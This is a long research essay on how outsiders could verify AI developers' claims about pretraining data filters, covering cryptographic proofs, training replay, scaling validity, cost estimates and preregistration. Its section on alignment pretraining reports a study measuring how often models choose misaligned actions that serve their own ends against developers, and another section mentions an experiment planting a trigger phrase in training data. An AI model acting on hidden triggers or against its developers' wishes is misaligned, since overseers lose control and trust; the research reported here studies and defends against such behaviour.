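A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Applied to training, it would let a developer keep its data and weights secret, and the auditor would not have to trust any chip. The obstacle is the computation a cryptographic proof requires, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times that of the original calculation or more. Proving one training step of VGG-11, an image model with about 10 million parameters, takes about 15 minutes according to Arun and colleagues and 22 according to Srivastava and colleagues.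 At 15 minutes a step, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months to prove, and those steps were much larger than VGG-11's.

Most recent work proves something smaller than a full training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning and ties them to the source of the data. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only how the finished model performs. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. Proving the operations that the prototype covers took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could help check a capability claim about secret weights, but it gives no evidence about what the model was trained on.

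### How far the methods reach

| Method | Largest training shown | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, 8.8 billion tokens | 1.3% of the run, plus replays |
| Replay with rounding logs | 23 million parameters from scratch; 117 million fine-tuned | Auditor's replay 1.3 to 1.7 times as long |
| Replay with a fixed order of arithmetic | 1 billion parameters; 8 billion in light fine-tuning | 67% and 126% longer |
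| Replay with measured tolerance | About 1 billion adjustable parameters, post-training | 14.3% |
| Hardware attestation | 124 million parameters; 8 billion fine-tuned | Under 11% for common operations |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training steps | About 10 million parameters | 15 to 22 minutes a step |

These runs are small even by the standards of academic research on filtering. If computing grows with parameters times tokens, each model that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 3,500 times as much as the GPT-2 run, and commercial runs are larger still. Nothing suggests that the overfitting test would stop working at those sizes, since the effect grew clearer with size and the test uses a fixed share of the run's computing. Replay is harder to scale because repeating even one segment of a very large model's training requires a cluster big enough to hold the model, so auditors would probably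 have to work on the developer's own machines.

If these methods worked at full scale, they would complete the check of a process claim. The auditor would know what the filter removed and that the remaining text produced this model. The auditor would not know what the model would have been like without the filter, because the record and the signature cover only the run that took place.

If a developer also trained a matching model on unfiltered data, it could submit the records of both runs, and outsiders could check the pair without training anything themselves. But proof of training data would make the match less exact because the seed depends on the corpus. The filtered and unfiltered runs would start from different weights and read their documents in different orders, so one pair would not be enough to isolate the effect of filtering.

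## Do small training runs predict results at frontier scale?

Measuring a filter's effect requires two otherwise matched models, one trained with the filter and one without, and developers rarely train such a pair at full size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as making design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. Developers and outside researchers therefore both train pairs of smaller models and assume that the results will hold for large ones. If that assumption is sound, a university group with a few machines can check many claims about pretraining; otherwise, it needs training runs much closer in size to the developer's own.

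### One change to one recipe

König and colleagues treat these experiments as a problem of cause and effect. A training recipe, written ψ, is everything a developer controls about a run, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, such as adding a filter, and the outcome y is whatever the researchers measure afterwards. The effect of the treatment is

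τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over the random variation that nobody controls. For a filter, τ is the difference in score between the filtered model and its unfiltered twin. That difference belongs to one recipe. O'Brien and colleagues measured a drop of about 13 points on a biology test for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A recipe with a hundred times as many parameters has its own τ, which could be larger, smaller or zero.

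König and colleagues sort the ways an experiment can misjudge τ by four types of validity borrowed from the social sciences. The right-hand column gives examples for filters.

| Type of validity | What it asks | How a filtering experiment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given how few runs there were? | The team trained one pair, and a second pair would have given a different gap |
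| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | The filtered corpus also had less science in it, and that lowered the score |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe that matters? | The filter works in a small model and not in a large one |
| Construct | Did the experiment measure what the claim is about? | The team filtered only the last part of training, but the claim is about all of it |

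Small matched pairs do well on most of these. They are cheap enough to repeat, which helps with chance, and because the researchers change only one thing, they can attribute the difference to it. The weak point is external validity. A small recipe ψ′ is a good substitute for the large recipe ψ only if

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

and no number of small runs can establish this. Each one improves the estimate on the right-hand side, while the left-hand side describes models that nobody has trained. A smooth trend across five small sizes doesn't solve the problem, because the trend could bend at the sixth. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to verify predictions across scale with additional runs at a larger scale. They add that a "scaling law", a formula fitted to small runs and used to predict large ones, is usually a claim that this kind of extrapolation works.

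Small training runs sometimes predict results at frontier scale. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such successes mostly involve predicting loss on general text, with the rest of the training recipe held fixed. Several teams have found that their scaling laws held only while the mix of pretraining text stayed the same, and another found that small models became poor guides to choosing data once other training settings changed. This matters for data filters because they change the mix of text.

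Effects on abilities that appear only above a certain size are even harder to predict from small runs. If neither model in a small pair can plan a laboratory procedure, the filter's measured effect on planning will be zero, even if the filter would have an effect in a larger model that can.

### Hiding single tokens

To predict a data filter's effect in a large model, researchers at least need to know how the effect changes across small ones. Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, measured this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and tried to filter out medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show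 dangerous abilities.

They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents because only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the documents it keeps.

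Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, because labelling them by hand would be impractical. They kept 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted, not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. In the milder version of the filter, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The stronger version, called removal, also replaces them with a placeholder.

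### Seven thousand times slower

Rathi and Radford express the filter's strength as a slowdown. They trained unfiltered models of different sizes and plotted each one's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall roughly on a line. They then took a filtered model, trained with computation C_f, and found the point where the unfiltered line reaches the same loss, at computation C_b:

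slowdown = C_f / C_b

Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for the document filter. The paper's appendix inverts the slowdown ratio, which would make every slowdown smaller than one.

If text grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of the parameters, so these slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. For the document filter, the equivalent is about 330 million. The 7,000 is inexact because the smallest models in the series had 61 million parameters and used about a 900th of the largest model's computation, so the matching point for token removal appears to lie outside the measured range. The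 exact figure depends on whether the trend continues there, though the slowdown would be large in any case.

Rathi and Radford also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on questions. Those trained on filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, token filtering cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, and one filtered model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The filtered models kept their general abilities, apart from a slight loss in biology. But the smaller models did too poorly on these questions, even without filtering, to show any effect of it. The evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow therefore comes from loss on medical text, because the questions could measure its effect at only one model size.

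### A stronger filter and a more capable model

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, but a safety team wants to know whether the filtered model can give dangerous help, regardless of what the unfiltered model can do. The result is therefore compatible with the view of Anthropic's Jerry Wei, who expected filtering to matter less as models learned to do their own research, and with that of the commenters who thought a capable model could work out the missing facts.

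Both quantities can rise together. Suppose that loss on medical text falls with computation C as A × C^(−α) for unfiltered models and as F × C^(−φ) for filtered ones, where A and F are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives

C_b = (A/F)^(1/α) × C_f^(φ/α)

slowdown = (F/A)^(1/α) × C_f^(1 − φ/α)

Rathi and Radford found that φ is smaller than α, so the slowdown increases with size. But as long as φ is above zero, C_b increases too, which means that a larger filtered model still knows more medicine than a smaller one. In a hypothetical case where φ is half of α, giving the largest model 10,000 times as much computation would raise the document filter's slowdown from 30 to 3,000. The filtered model, now with about 180 billion parameters, would go from matching an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters to matching one of 3.3 billion. The filter would be a hundred times more effective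 as measured by slowdown, even though the model would know more medicine.

The slowdown does not measure tool use. It describes how well a model predicts medical text from what it learned in training, whereas a search engine supplies the text directly. Testing Wei's expectation would require giving filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes the same search tools and practical tasks. If the performance gap shrank as the models grew, he would be right, even if the slowdown kept rising.

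Rathi and Radford share some of the insiders' worry. They write that scaling might be "U-shaped", with sufficiently capable models learning a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter or from a few examples found by searching. They call for measurements beyond 7 billion parameters. They think filtering would still help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitor more written reasoning to examine. This advantage is little help with open-weight models.

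Part of Rathi and Radford's recipe also may not scale. They labelled the training text with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a frontier developer has no stronger model to use. When they flipped some of their best classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Experiments with small models would not reveal this problem unless the researchers deliberately used a weak labeller. Rathi and Radford did try weaker labellers, and their token classifiers learned to outperform the labels they were trained on, but their document classifiers did not.

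### When the best filter is no filter

Most filters that developers use are unrelated to safety. They remove spam, garbled pages and repetitive text to try to improve the model in general. Researchers have compared these filters in training runs of widely varying sizes and found that small experiments can be badly misleading.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The mildest filter kept about half the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. The team trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as needed, and measured loss on three other collections of text. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters helped, and the team saw no sign that the unfiltered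 sample would ever catch up with those four. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions if training went on long enough.

The larger models even learned from scrambled text. When Mohri and colleagues added extra web pages with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model with enough training did better with most amounts of this text than without it. They suggest that a scrambled sentence about Paris still places "France" near "Paris", which is a clue to how the two are connected.

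From runs at several sizes, they predict that the whole 240-trillion-token archive could outperform a standard filtered version once training reaches about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their largest model size is 7 billion parameters, and training a model that size on 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The prediction extrapolates to more than 200 million times that amount, and König and colleagues' objection applies to it in full.

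Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, ran a broader comparison at Meta. They trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of a web corpus that they had filtered or partly rewritten. To each version they fitted a standard formula:

loss ≈ A × D^(−α) + B × N^(−β) + E

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Earlier work had found that changes to a model's architecture mainly alter the multipliers A and B. Ardalani and colleagues found that changes to the data also alter the exponents, and curves with different exponents can cross.

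In an invented example, let the avoidable loss be 1.0 × C^(−0.1) with one data filter and 1.5 × C^(−0.2) with another, where C is computation relative to the smallest run. The second filter's avoidable loss is 50% higher in the smallest run, equal at about 58 times the computation, and 40% lower at 10,000 times. A team that tested only the smallest size would choose the wrong filter for the largest run. Ardalani and colleagues say that small experiments often lead to misleading conclusions about data, and recommend comparing whole curves. In their experiments, the best filter also depended partly on which kind of text they used to measure loss.

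Neither study shows that safety filters fail at scale. Quality filters aim to improve general ability, so they fail if they remove text that a large model could have learned from. A safety filter is meant to remove text that would teach the model a dangerous subject. Mohri and colleagues found that large models benefit from text that a filter would have removed, but if that text taught a dangerous subject, the benefit would be the reason to filter it. Their mildest filter also removed half the corpus, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 8% of documents.

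Two of the findings may still carry over to safety filters. If large models can learn from scrambled pages, they may also learn from the fragments a safety filter leaves behind, which would support the commenters on Wei's statement. A developer that drops its quality filters would also have to run its safety filter on raw web pages, which are messier than the cleaned text on which O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford tested their filters. The experiments on quality filters don't measure either effect, but they do give good reason to distrust any ranking of safety filters based on tests at a single small size. That would include the finding that token filters beat document filters, if it had been tested at only one size.

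### Teaching a model what AI systems are like

Pretraining data may affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict this text might behave the same way when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first saw ordinary text. The second saw text with most discussion of AI filtered out, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. The third and fourth saw ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

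The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI system's own ends against the wishes of its developers or users. The artificial documents covered the same kinds of situation as 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
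|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence than the headline fall from 45% to 9%, because it was measured on situations that the model had not read thousands of documents about. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The paper's error bars reflect variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not variation between training runs. The 36-point fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain.

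These scores are for base models, which aren't normally deployed as assistants. Tice and colleagues therefore gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on good examples remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

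Before post-training, the model trained on bad examples did worse than the ordinary model on the questions with matching documents, but afterwards it did better. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. Testing only the base models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the finished product, so outsiders who pretrain models to check such a claim also need a realistic version of the developer's post-training, which developers seldom describe in enough detail to copy.

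The multiple-choice scenarios also measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself does when it has tools and a long task. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both this study and *Deep Ignorance*, has written that the team used simple models because of its budget and that the effect may be stronger or weaker in larger ones. He also reports that the method did not prevent the misalignment that appears after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

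### Adding text is easier to test than removing it

Researchers can study some of these questions in larger models without pretraining one from scratch. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples during only the last 10% of base training, a stage called midtraining, gave most of the benefit. Researchers can therefore take a large base model released by someone else and continue its training with extra documents. O'Brien says his organisation, Geodesic Research, has been running midtraining experiments on Nemotron 3 120B, an open model from NVIDIA with 120 billion parameters. Geodesic has not yet published its paper on the method. He reports early results in which the model acts on what the added documents teach and keeps its general abilities. This is a necessary step towards replicating *Alignment Pretraining* at that size, but not a replication. He also has the impression that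 Anthropic has found documents about well-behaved AI helpful, but he gives no figures.

Outsiders can't use this shortcut to test filtering, because an open base model has already been trained on whatever its developer left in, and filtering later text cannot undo that. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective. An outsider who filtered only the last 10% would be testing a much weaker measure than the one a developer claims to have used. This is the problem König and colleagues call construct validity, since the researchers would be testing the wrong treatment even though the model is the right size. They give a similar example from privacy research, where teams fine-tune a model repeatedly on some text to estimate how much it would memorize from a single pass in pretraining. The model memorizes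 more from fine-tuning, so the experiments overstate the risk.

### How large is large enough?

Outside researchers could test a predicted trend in steps. After measuring the slowdown up to 1.8 billion parameters, they would publish a prediction for 7 billion and then train the pair of models at that size. A correct prediction would give them better reason to trust the next one. If it failed, they would learn that the trend had changed before anyone relied on it. DeepSeek's successful prediction covered a thousandfold increase in computation. The same increase from Rathi and Radford's largest model would reach about 57 billion parameters.

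Tice and colleagues say each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for training. If compute grows with parameters times tokens, a 57-billion-parameter model trained in Rathi and Radford's proportions would take roughly 17 times as long, or 350,000 hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about two weeks to train each model and a month to train the pair. This estimate ignores the extra difficulty of training across many machines, and a careful study would need several model sizes and more than one pair. A cluster of that size is far larger than the eight processors on which Rathi and Radford trained their largest models, but well short of the tens of thousands that König and colleagues say a frontier model requires.

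In his more recent comments on Geodesic's work, O'Brien mentions midtraining experiments and negotiations for computing power, but not the study of filtering across model sizes that Geodesic had hoped to run with EleutherAI. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* addresses part of the same question, but for medical rather than weapons knowledge and only in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

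A pair of small training runs, one with filtering and one without, is enough for outsiders to refute a sweeping claim, such as that filtering can never remove a subject without ruining general ability. It can also reveal a faulty filter before anyone spends money on a larger test. Small runs cannot show whether a filter would protect a particular frontier model, and developers face the same limit. If Anthropic based its decision against filtering on models much smaller than the ones it sells, it was extrapolating too, and the sizes of its test runs would show by how much.

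## Could insiders run the experiments that outsiders design?

Testing whether a filter's effect holds in larger models requires larger training runs, which developers are best placed to carry out. They have the corpus, the code, the filter, the machines and staff who can keep a run going on thousands of processors. They have usually also trained one of the two models needed for the comparison, either the filtered or the unfiltered one, and need to train only the other. An outside group would have to train both.

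Insiders can also test a filter with the developer's own training recipe, on which the filter's effect depends. To test a filter in Claude, outsiders would need Anthropic's corpus, settings and scale. Outside experiments would also create security risks. Outsiders who trained a frontier-scale model on unfiltered text would create another powerful model that could be stolen, and if they used the developer's corpus, its most dangerous documents would have to leave the developer's machines.

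People who accept these arguments conclude that the developer's staff should run the experiments and outsiders should check the records. The strength of this case depends on how much a comparison costs and whether anyone has reason to trust the result.

### What a matched pair costs

In the online discussion of Jerry Wei's statement about filtering, one participant put the price of training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens at about $20,000, and added that the price rises in line with both numbers. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that run takes

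6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²² operations

so a dollar buys about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that of Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. At the forum rate, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $22 million and one the size of Grok-3's about $0.5 billion. A matched pair would cost an outside group twice as much, $44 million or $1 billion. A developer that could use its released model as half of the pair would pay for one run.

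The forum rate is a little low for academic work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, assumes a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an H100, and several teams have published the processor hours they used. The table prices those hours at $2 each, except in the last row, which uses the developers' own cost figure. The table includes *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), both studies of safety measures during pretraining, and *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model.

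| Training run | Processor hours | Cost | Cost at the forum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*: 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 6,300 (GH200) | $12,600 | $10,000 |
| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*: 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | about 5,000 (H100) | $10,000 | $6,800 |
| Tice and colleagues: 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | about 20,000 (H100) | $40,000 | $25,300 |
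| *EngGPT2*: 5.7 × 10²² operations | about 250,000 (mostly A100) | €500,000 | $63,000 |

The first three runs cost between 1.3 and 1.6 times the forum rate. The fourth cost about eight times as much, mainly because its developers used an older, slower chip.

The scaled figures are roughly right at the top end. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the successor to Grok-3, cost $490 million, so $0.5 billion for Grok-3 may be slightly high. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's training at $40 million for hardware and energy, nearly double the forum-rate figure. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on chips available before its release in March 2023, so a run that size should now cost less.

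A price per run omits much of an experiment's cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, because teams also run trials and some attempts fail. In the four models they studied closely, research staff's pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. Filtering studies have these overheads too. At the forum rate, each full-length model that O'Brien and colleagues trained would cost about $25,000, but their computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs was $476,000, enough for about 19 such models.

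An outside group would need access to a large cluster as well as the money to pay for time on it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the portion of that cost attributable to the training run. A developer already has such a cluster, while an outside group would have to find someone willing to rent one out for a few months.

For insiders, the constraint is time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Training a twin on the same cluster would occupy it for another three to five months, when the company would rather be training its next model. A developer therefore has stronger commercial reasons not to train the twin than the rental price suggests.

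### How much of a developer's budget would it take?

Developers already train many models that they never release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The final training runs for the models it released over roughly that period come to about $1.4 billion, taking the high end of every range Epoch gives and using the forum rate to convert operations to dollars where Epoch gives only operations. That leaves more than $3 billion for experiments, unreleased models and other research.

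Spending has risen a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. An extra training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about 0.2% of that, and one the size of Grok-3's about 5%. A company could reasonably refuse the larger run because of its cost, but it would be hard to justify refusing the smaller one for that reason.

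Tests at intermediate sizes are cheaper still. Training a matched pair of 57-billion-parameter models would take roughly 350,000 H100 hours per model and cost about $1.4 million in total at $2 an hour. This is three times O'Brien and colleagues' whole computing contract but 0.014% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter.

### Ten experiments in one run

A developer could cut the cost further by putting several experiments into the same training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. One inserted documents about fictitious people and events to see how often a model must read a fact before learning it. Another planted a trigger phrase that made the model repeat its user's prompt. Others added the answers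 to public tests or kept certain texts out of the training data.

One training run can hold all ten experiments because each has its own outcome. The team measures the effect of the fictitious documents with questions about the fictitious people, and the trigger phrase should make no difference to those answers. If the experiments are independent, comparing this one model with an unmodified twin gives the effect of each. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ten separate runs would have cost about $58,000.

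Bordt and Pawelczyk also avoided most of the computation needed to train a comparison model. They gave their model the same starting weights and training batches as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 1B, apart from the experimental changes. This let them start the comparison model from the institute's checkpoint at step 90,000 and train only the last 10,000 steps. Developers can do the same with their own models. Outsiders could do it here because the institute had published its checkpoints, data and data order.

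The experiments barely affected the model's general ability. It answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the twin, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Meta's Llama 3 had a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). If a developer allowed outsiders the same 1.8% of a corpus that size, they would have 270 billion tokens, more than Bordt and Pawelczyk's whole corpus. A developer unwilling to put outsiders' experiments into a model it plans to sell could include them in the smaller trial runs it does anyway.

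Including outsiders' experiments in a developer's full-sized training run would have a scientific advantage, because corpus size can change the result. Hubble inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. When the number of copies was the same, models trained on the larger corpus memorized less of nearly every kind of text.

### When experiments interfere

The shared design fails if one experiment changes another's outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence as follows. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the run contains the set S of experiments. The experiments are independent if

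Y_i({i}) and Y_i({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every i and every set T of the other experiments. In other words, adding the other experiments makes no difference to what the team measures in experiment i.

Checking every combination of ten experiments would require more than a thousand training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead take a partly trained checkpoint and train it for another 100 steps, with one experiment's material making up about 1% of the data. They measure every experiment's outcome, then repeat the process for each of the other experiments. As they expected, the method detected interference when they trained the checkpoint on the answers to an easy science test, which raised its score on a harder version by 6.2 points. They found no sign of interference among their own experiments, either at this size or in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

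The Hubble team checked for interference more directly. They had inserted copyrighted-style passages, personal details and test questions into the same training runs, so they trained three more models with 1 billion parameters, each with only one of these kinds of text inserted. Each model behaved like the one trained with all three when tested on its own kind of text.

Filtering is harder to fit into a shared run than these experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 100-step test doesn't work for an experiment that keeps texts out of the whole run, because the checkpoint has already been trained on them and 100 steps without them changes almost nothing. The team included one such experiment but could not test it for interference. In that experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word without having been trained on them in that exact form, which matters for filters.

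Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that changing a large share of the data may alter the model's overall behaviour and so affect every other experiment in the same run. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed over 8% of the documents, several times the total change in the ten-experiment run. A narrow filter that removes less than 1% might be able to share a run, but two filters aimed at neighbouring parts of biology probably could not share one, because each would affect the other's test scores.

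Randomisation might help with a narrow filter. The Hubble team decided at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256, so that every model contained its own control group. A developer could do something similar by dividing a harmless stand-in subject into 40 topics and filtering out 20 chosen at random. If scores typically varied by 10 points from one topic to another, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of

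10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 points

An experiment with a single model could then detect an effect as large as the 13-point drop O'Brien and colleagues measured, but would probably miss a 3-point drop. It would also understate the full filter's effect, because a model can learn about a filtered topic from a related one left in the training data. It could not show whether the model helps with a long task that draws on all the topics.

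### Who chooses the question?

The cost argument is largely right, but it doesn't address who decides what to test and what to publish. At any time since 2025, Anthropic's staff could have run a careful study of how filtering's effect changes with model size, but the company has not published one.

A developer can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose it trains ten pairs of models with ten slightly different filters, each of which truly lowers a dangerous-knowledge score by 3 points. If chance moves each measurement by about 1 point, the best of the ten will on average show a drop of 4.5 points and the worst a drop of 1.5. A company that wanted to advertise its filter could publish the first, and one that had decided against filtering could cite the second. Both would be honest measurements, and an auditor who repeated the chosen run exactly would get the same result.

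*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that open code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the models, prompts and settings that researchers tried before choosing it. Outsiders would have to test the alternatives themselves, and few have the time or money. The paper argues that the original researchers should declare their choices in advance, because they know the history of the experiment.

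Outside groups such as EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have said that computing power limits what they can study. Bordt and Pawelczyk wanted to train the largest model they could, and their budget only just covered one with 1.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model would have needed several weeks on 16 times as many processors. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the share of a frontier training run that an outside group could afford on a fixed budget shrinks by a factor of about 14 every three years.

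Some outsiders can train large models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024 and is now run mainly by a nonprofit called Open Athena (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026), trained a model with 32 billion parameters. In *Training Marin 32B* (2025), on the Google Open Source Blog, the team reports that one person kept the run going on most days. The shortage of skilled staff may therefore matter less than the shortage of machines.

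### Agreeing the design before the run

Outsiders could design the experiment and the developer could run it. To test a filter, before any of the models were trained, the outsiders would write down the definition of harmful text, the model sizes, the number of model pairs, the tests, and the difference in scores that would count as an effect. They could also write the filter, so that nobody could blame a negative result on a crude classifier built by a company that expected filtering to fail.

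Outsiders would need some knowledge of the developer's pipeline to design these experiments well. They could develop a filter on mock data, as the evaluator did in the EleutherAI and OpenMined trial, and have the developer run it on the real documents. They would still need a small trial on real data, since good scores on artificial documents misled Anthropic's team. The written design should set the number of trials allowed and require the team to report them all.

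Marin already works in much this way. It invites anyone to join and try a new dataset, training algorithm or evaluation, so the person who designs an experiment need not belong to the organisation that pays for it. Under Marin's guidelines, a contributor opens a public page for each experiment that describes the change and predicts the outcome, which serves as a preregistration. The contributor then submits code with a very small test run and a cost estimate, and reviewers look at both before approving the full experiment. The contributor posts the results on the same page, with links to the training logs.

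The guidelines also ask contributors to update the description as the experiment proceeds. That is sensible for a research team, but a sceptical outsider would want an unaltered copy of the first version. Marin has less reason than a commercial developer to hide a bad result, since its policy is to publish its failures and it doesn't sell a model whose safety it has to defend.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's tenth experiment is closer to the proposed arrangement. Another research group designed it without knowing the details of the other nine, and Bordt and Pawelczyk included it in their training run. It replaced 1.5 billion tokens with other text from the same source, in three patterns. They call it a first test of collaborative experimentation and give no results, so it shows only that one team can run an experiment another team designed. They note that few open training runs contain controlled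 experiments, and name Apertus, an open language model, as an exception.

Preregistration has a gap when the same company designs and runs the experiment, because it may already know the answer. It could test a filter privately, see that it fails, and then register the same test as if for the first time. This is less likely when outsiders choose the question, though a developer that has run thousands of experiments may still have an idea of how a new one will turn out. It could then accept only the proposals whose results it expects to like. Publishing every proposal, with the reason for each refusal, would at least make this selection visible.

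### Reporting every run and opening the models

The developer would also have to report every run in the experiment, including those that crashed or gave unwelcome results. Outsiders can't verify this from the published results. An auditor with records of how the company allocated its machines could look for unreported runs that used the same filter or corpus. This takes much less work than training a model, and it's one of the few checks on selective reporting that require access to the company's internal records.

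The last condition is access to the models. If the developer keeps both models in every pair, along with their checkpoints, outsiders can run the relearning test on both, as well as tests the developer never thought of. The models can stay on the developer's machines, which matters because the unfiltered one might be dangerous to release. An auditor could replay segments of both training runs to check the data, and compare the two configuration files to see whether anything other than the filter had changed.

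An experiment of this kind could be large enough to be informative without being very expensive. Training five pairs of models the size of Tice and colleagues' would cost about $400,000 at $2 an hour and would show how much results vary between runs. Training one pair with 57 billion parameters would cost another $1.4 million and would test whether the effect holds at a larger scale. The $1.8 million total excludes staff, testing and failed runs, but even four times that amount would be under 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

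### How drug companies run their own trials

Drug companies have long paid for and organised most of the trials that decide whether their products reach the market. They have the most to gain from a good result, but they also have the drug, the money and the staff. Because companies were much more likely to publish successful trials than failures, regulators and journals learned not to trust published results alone. Sponsors in the United States now have to register most later-stage trials in a public database and post the results there, although not all of them comply on time. The US Food and Drug Administration can agree on a trial's design with the company beforehand. It also receives data on individual patients, which its statisticians can reanalyse, and sends inspectors to the hospitals that took part.

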